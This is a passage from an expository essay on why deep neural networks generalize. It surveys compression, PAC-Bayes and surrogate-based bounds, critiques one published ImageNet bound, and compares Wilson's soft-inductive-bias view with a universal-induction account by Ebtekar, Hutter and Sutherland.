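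The surrogate is the shortest weight vector that fits the labels without their noise. The third term is its training error on the noisy labels, which equals the average squared noise, about σ². The first term measures how much fitting the noise worsens predictions on new data. It vanishes when the features have a few strong directions and very many weak ones, because the learner can then fit the noise using weak directions that barely affect predictions on new examples. Uniform convergence shows that the middle term also vanishes, so the total tends to σ², the lowest possible risk.

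For a simplified version of the flipped-noise example, Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by keeping some information about the sample and randomly redrawing the rest. Discarding a few bits is enough to restore uniform convergence. This is only a partial defense of uniform convergence, because the first term needs its own problem-specific argument. For the networks that people train in practice, nobody has a formula for the learned weights from which to build a surrogate.

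### Bounds from short descriptions

The bounds that give useful numbers for networks mostly go back to the union bound, with unequal shares. Before seeing the data, assign each predictor in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to h with failure probability δP(h). The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

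R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) turns this into a procedure in which one trains a network by any method, compresses it, and measures the size C of the compressed file in bits. Because a code that gives short files to some predictors must give long ones to others, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

The CIFAR-10 network with 1.6 million weights takes up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, and the bound on its gap is then about 19, which is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 99% confidence, the file would have to shrink to about 180 bytes. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the file could be as large as 4.6 kilobytes.

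This bound passes the random-label test. If each of 50,000 images gets one of ten equally likely labels, the labels contain 50,000 · ln 10, or about 115,000 nats, of information. A network that reproduces them all needs a description at least that long on average, about 21 kilobytes, which makes the bound at least 1.07 and therefore vacuous. The bound can still be small for a network trained on real labels, whereas a bound based on the class alone has the same value for both networks.

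PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln(1/P(h)) with the divergence of a posterior from a prior. Dziugaite and Roy used them in 2017 to get non-vacuous bounds for networks with random weights, by choosing the posterior that made the bound small. Zhou and others applied compression bounds to ImageNet in 2019, and Lotfi and others tightened them in 2022. These results bound the average error of a randomly perturbed network or the error of a compressed one. In the flipped-noise example, deleting w₂ leaves a classifier with a good bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem rules out extending that bound to the original classifier.

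In 2024 Lotfi and others extended the approach to language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2. The usual loss for a language model is the logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to the next token (a word or part of one), and this has no upper limit. One way to limit it is to mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. With a 10% share spread over 50,000 tokens, the loss is at most 13.1 nats. This range multiplies the square root in the bound. If 10 billion tokens counted as separate examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 nat per token would require compressing the model to about 21 megabytes. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the proof also needs a version of the inequality for dependent data. Again the guarantee covers the compressed model, which may predict worse than the original.

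### Certificates for unmodified networks

A surrogate can also carry a numerical guarantee back to the original network. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use the fact that if a network f errs on an example, then either the surrogate h errs on it or the two disagree:

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)].

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on R(h). Fresh unlabeled examples are enough to estimate the disagreement, and with 10,000 of them Hoeffding's inequality adds only 1.5 percentage points to the estimate at 99% confidence. This approach is related to the decomposition by Negrea and colleagues, but it can be computed.

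One kind of surrogate depends on only a few training examples. For any fixed choice of those examples, the rest are fresh test data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them, and a union bound covers all the possible choices. Under the version of this bound that Bazinet and colleagues use, a predictor determined by 100 of 60,000 examples has a gap of at most about 8 points with 99% confidence. With 1,000 examples, the bound is 21 points.

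*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) also leaves the network unmodified. Its bound is the sum of the error of a simple decoder that works from the network's internal representation, the disagreement between decoder and network, and a term for the stability of training. For a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained on CIFAR-10, the bound is 8.0 percentage points above the test error. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% on MNIST for deep convolutional networks with test errors of 0.8% to 1.0%.

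*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim, giving ImageNet bounds for 30 unmodified pretrained networks with up to 645 million weights. Than and Phan divide the inputs into 200 regions and add to the training error a quantity computed from the number of training examples in each region. The table compares two of their bounds, for regions placed at random, the simplest choice, with the Hoeffding bound from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, all at 95% confidence. Building the regions around clusters of the validation images lowers the first bound to 30.0%.

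| Network | Weights | Test error | Than and Phan | Hoeffding on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT L 16 | 304 million | 20.3% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| RegNet Y 128GF | 645 million | 11.8% | 42.2% | 12.3% |

However, the theorem cannot be right for networks trained on the sample. The quantity it adds to the training error depends only on the regions and the counts, so for the random regions it is 36.7 points for every network. The ImageNet network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a training error of 4.8%, so the theorem would guarantee a true error of at most 41%. Its true error is 99.9%. The proof wrongly assumes that, given the trained network, the training examples in a region are still typical of new examples there. This is true of a network fixed before the sample is drawn, but Hoeffding's inequality already gives a much smaller bound for such a network.

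The bound in the last column uses only the oldest tool, concentration for a single fixed predictor, and is tighter than every bound computed from training data. It holds only if nobody used the validation images to choose the network. It also doesn't explain why the network generalizes, which is what most of this research aims to do.

### Whether existing theory is enough

Wilson holds that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." The supposedly strange behavior also occurs in simple models. A polynomial of degree 150, with heavier penalties on its higher-order coefficients, fits a straight line when the data lie on one, and it can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, meaning that the learner favors simple functions without excluding complex ones from the class. PAC-Bayes and file-size bounds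 are tighter when the learned function is one the learner favors, but VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't take the preference into account.

That is a good answer to the random-label experiments. It doesn't explain why SGD on real data finds networks that compress well, and the bounds are still far from the test error unless the compression is extreme. Wilson accepts that networks remain distinctive in some ways, including their ability to learn useful representations.

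There is also a limit on what any bound can do if it looks only at the sample and the learned predictor. Let D be uniform over 2n points, and compare two situations:

- The true labeling f is random, and the learner happens to be one that always outputs f, whatever the data. Its risk is 0.
- The true labeling f is random, and the learner outputs a random labeling that agrees with f on the sample. It misses about half of the points it has not seen, so its risk is about 30%.

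In both situations, the output is a uniformly random labeling and the sample agrees with it, so the sample and output together have the same distribution. A bound that is valid in the second situation must usually be about 30% or more. It is then just as large in the first, where the true risk is 0. So no bound that uses only the sample and the output is tight for every algorithm. A tight bound has to use something else, such as knowledge of the algorithm or a prior that suits the problem.

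*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) is about the choice of prior. Suppose an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, with values in the same range, satisfies f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, fits these values, and so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 computed modulo 19, which gives f(0) = 9. The first belongs to the class of linear functions and the second to the class of cubics that begin x³ − 4x², and each class has only 361 members. Learning theory guarantees the same small generalization gap for both classes and gives no reason to prefer the first. Experience with earlier problems does not help either, because generalizing from them to the next is itself a learning problem. The paper's summary is that "we can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but not both."

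Their proposal starts from Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. A program's length depends on the programming language, so they measure it relative to all the information a learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its own code already contains information about the data.

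Wilson's file-size bound relies on the same preference for short descriptions, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Wilson considers it enough that a compressible network with low training error must have low risk, while Ebtekar and colleagues also want to explain why low training error and a short description should occur together on a new problem. Their ideal predictor is not computable and gives no error bound for any particular network. They call the evidence that current AI systems approximate it preliminary, and they cite several philosophers who dispute that it is the right standard for induction.
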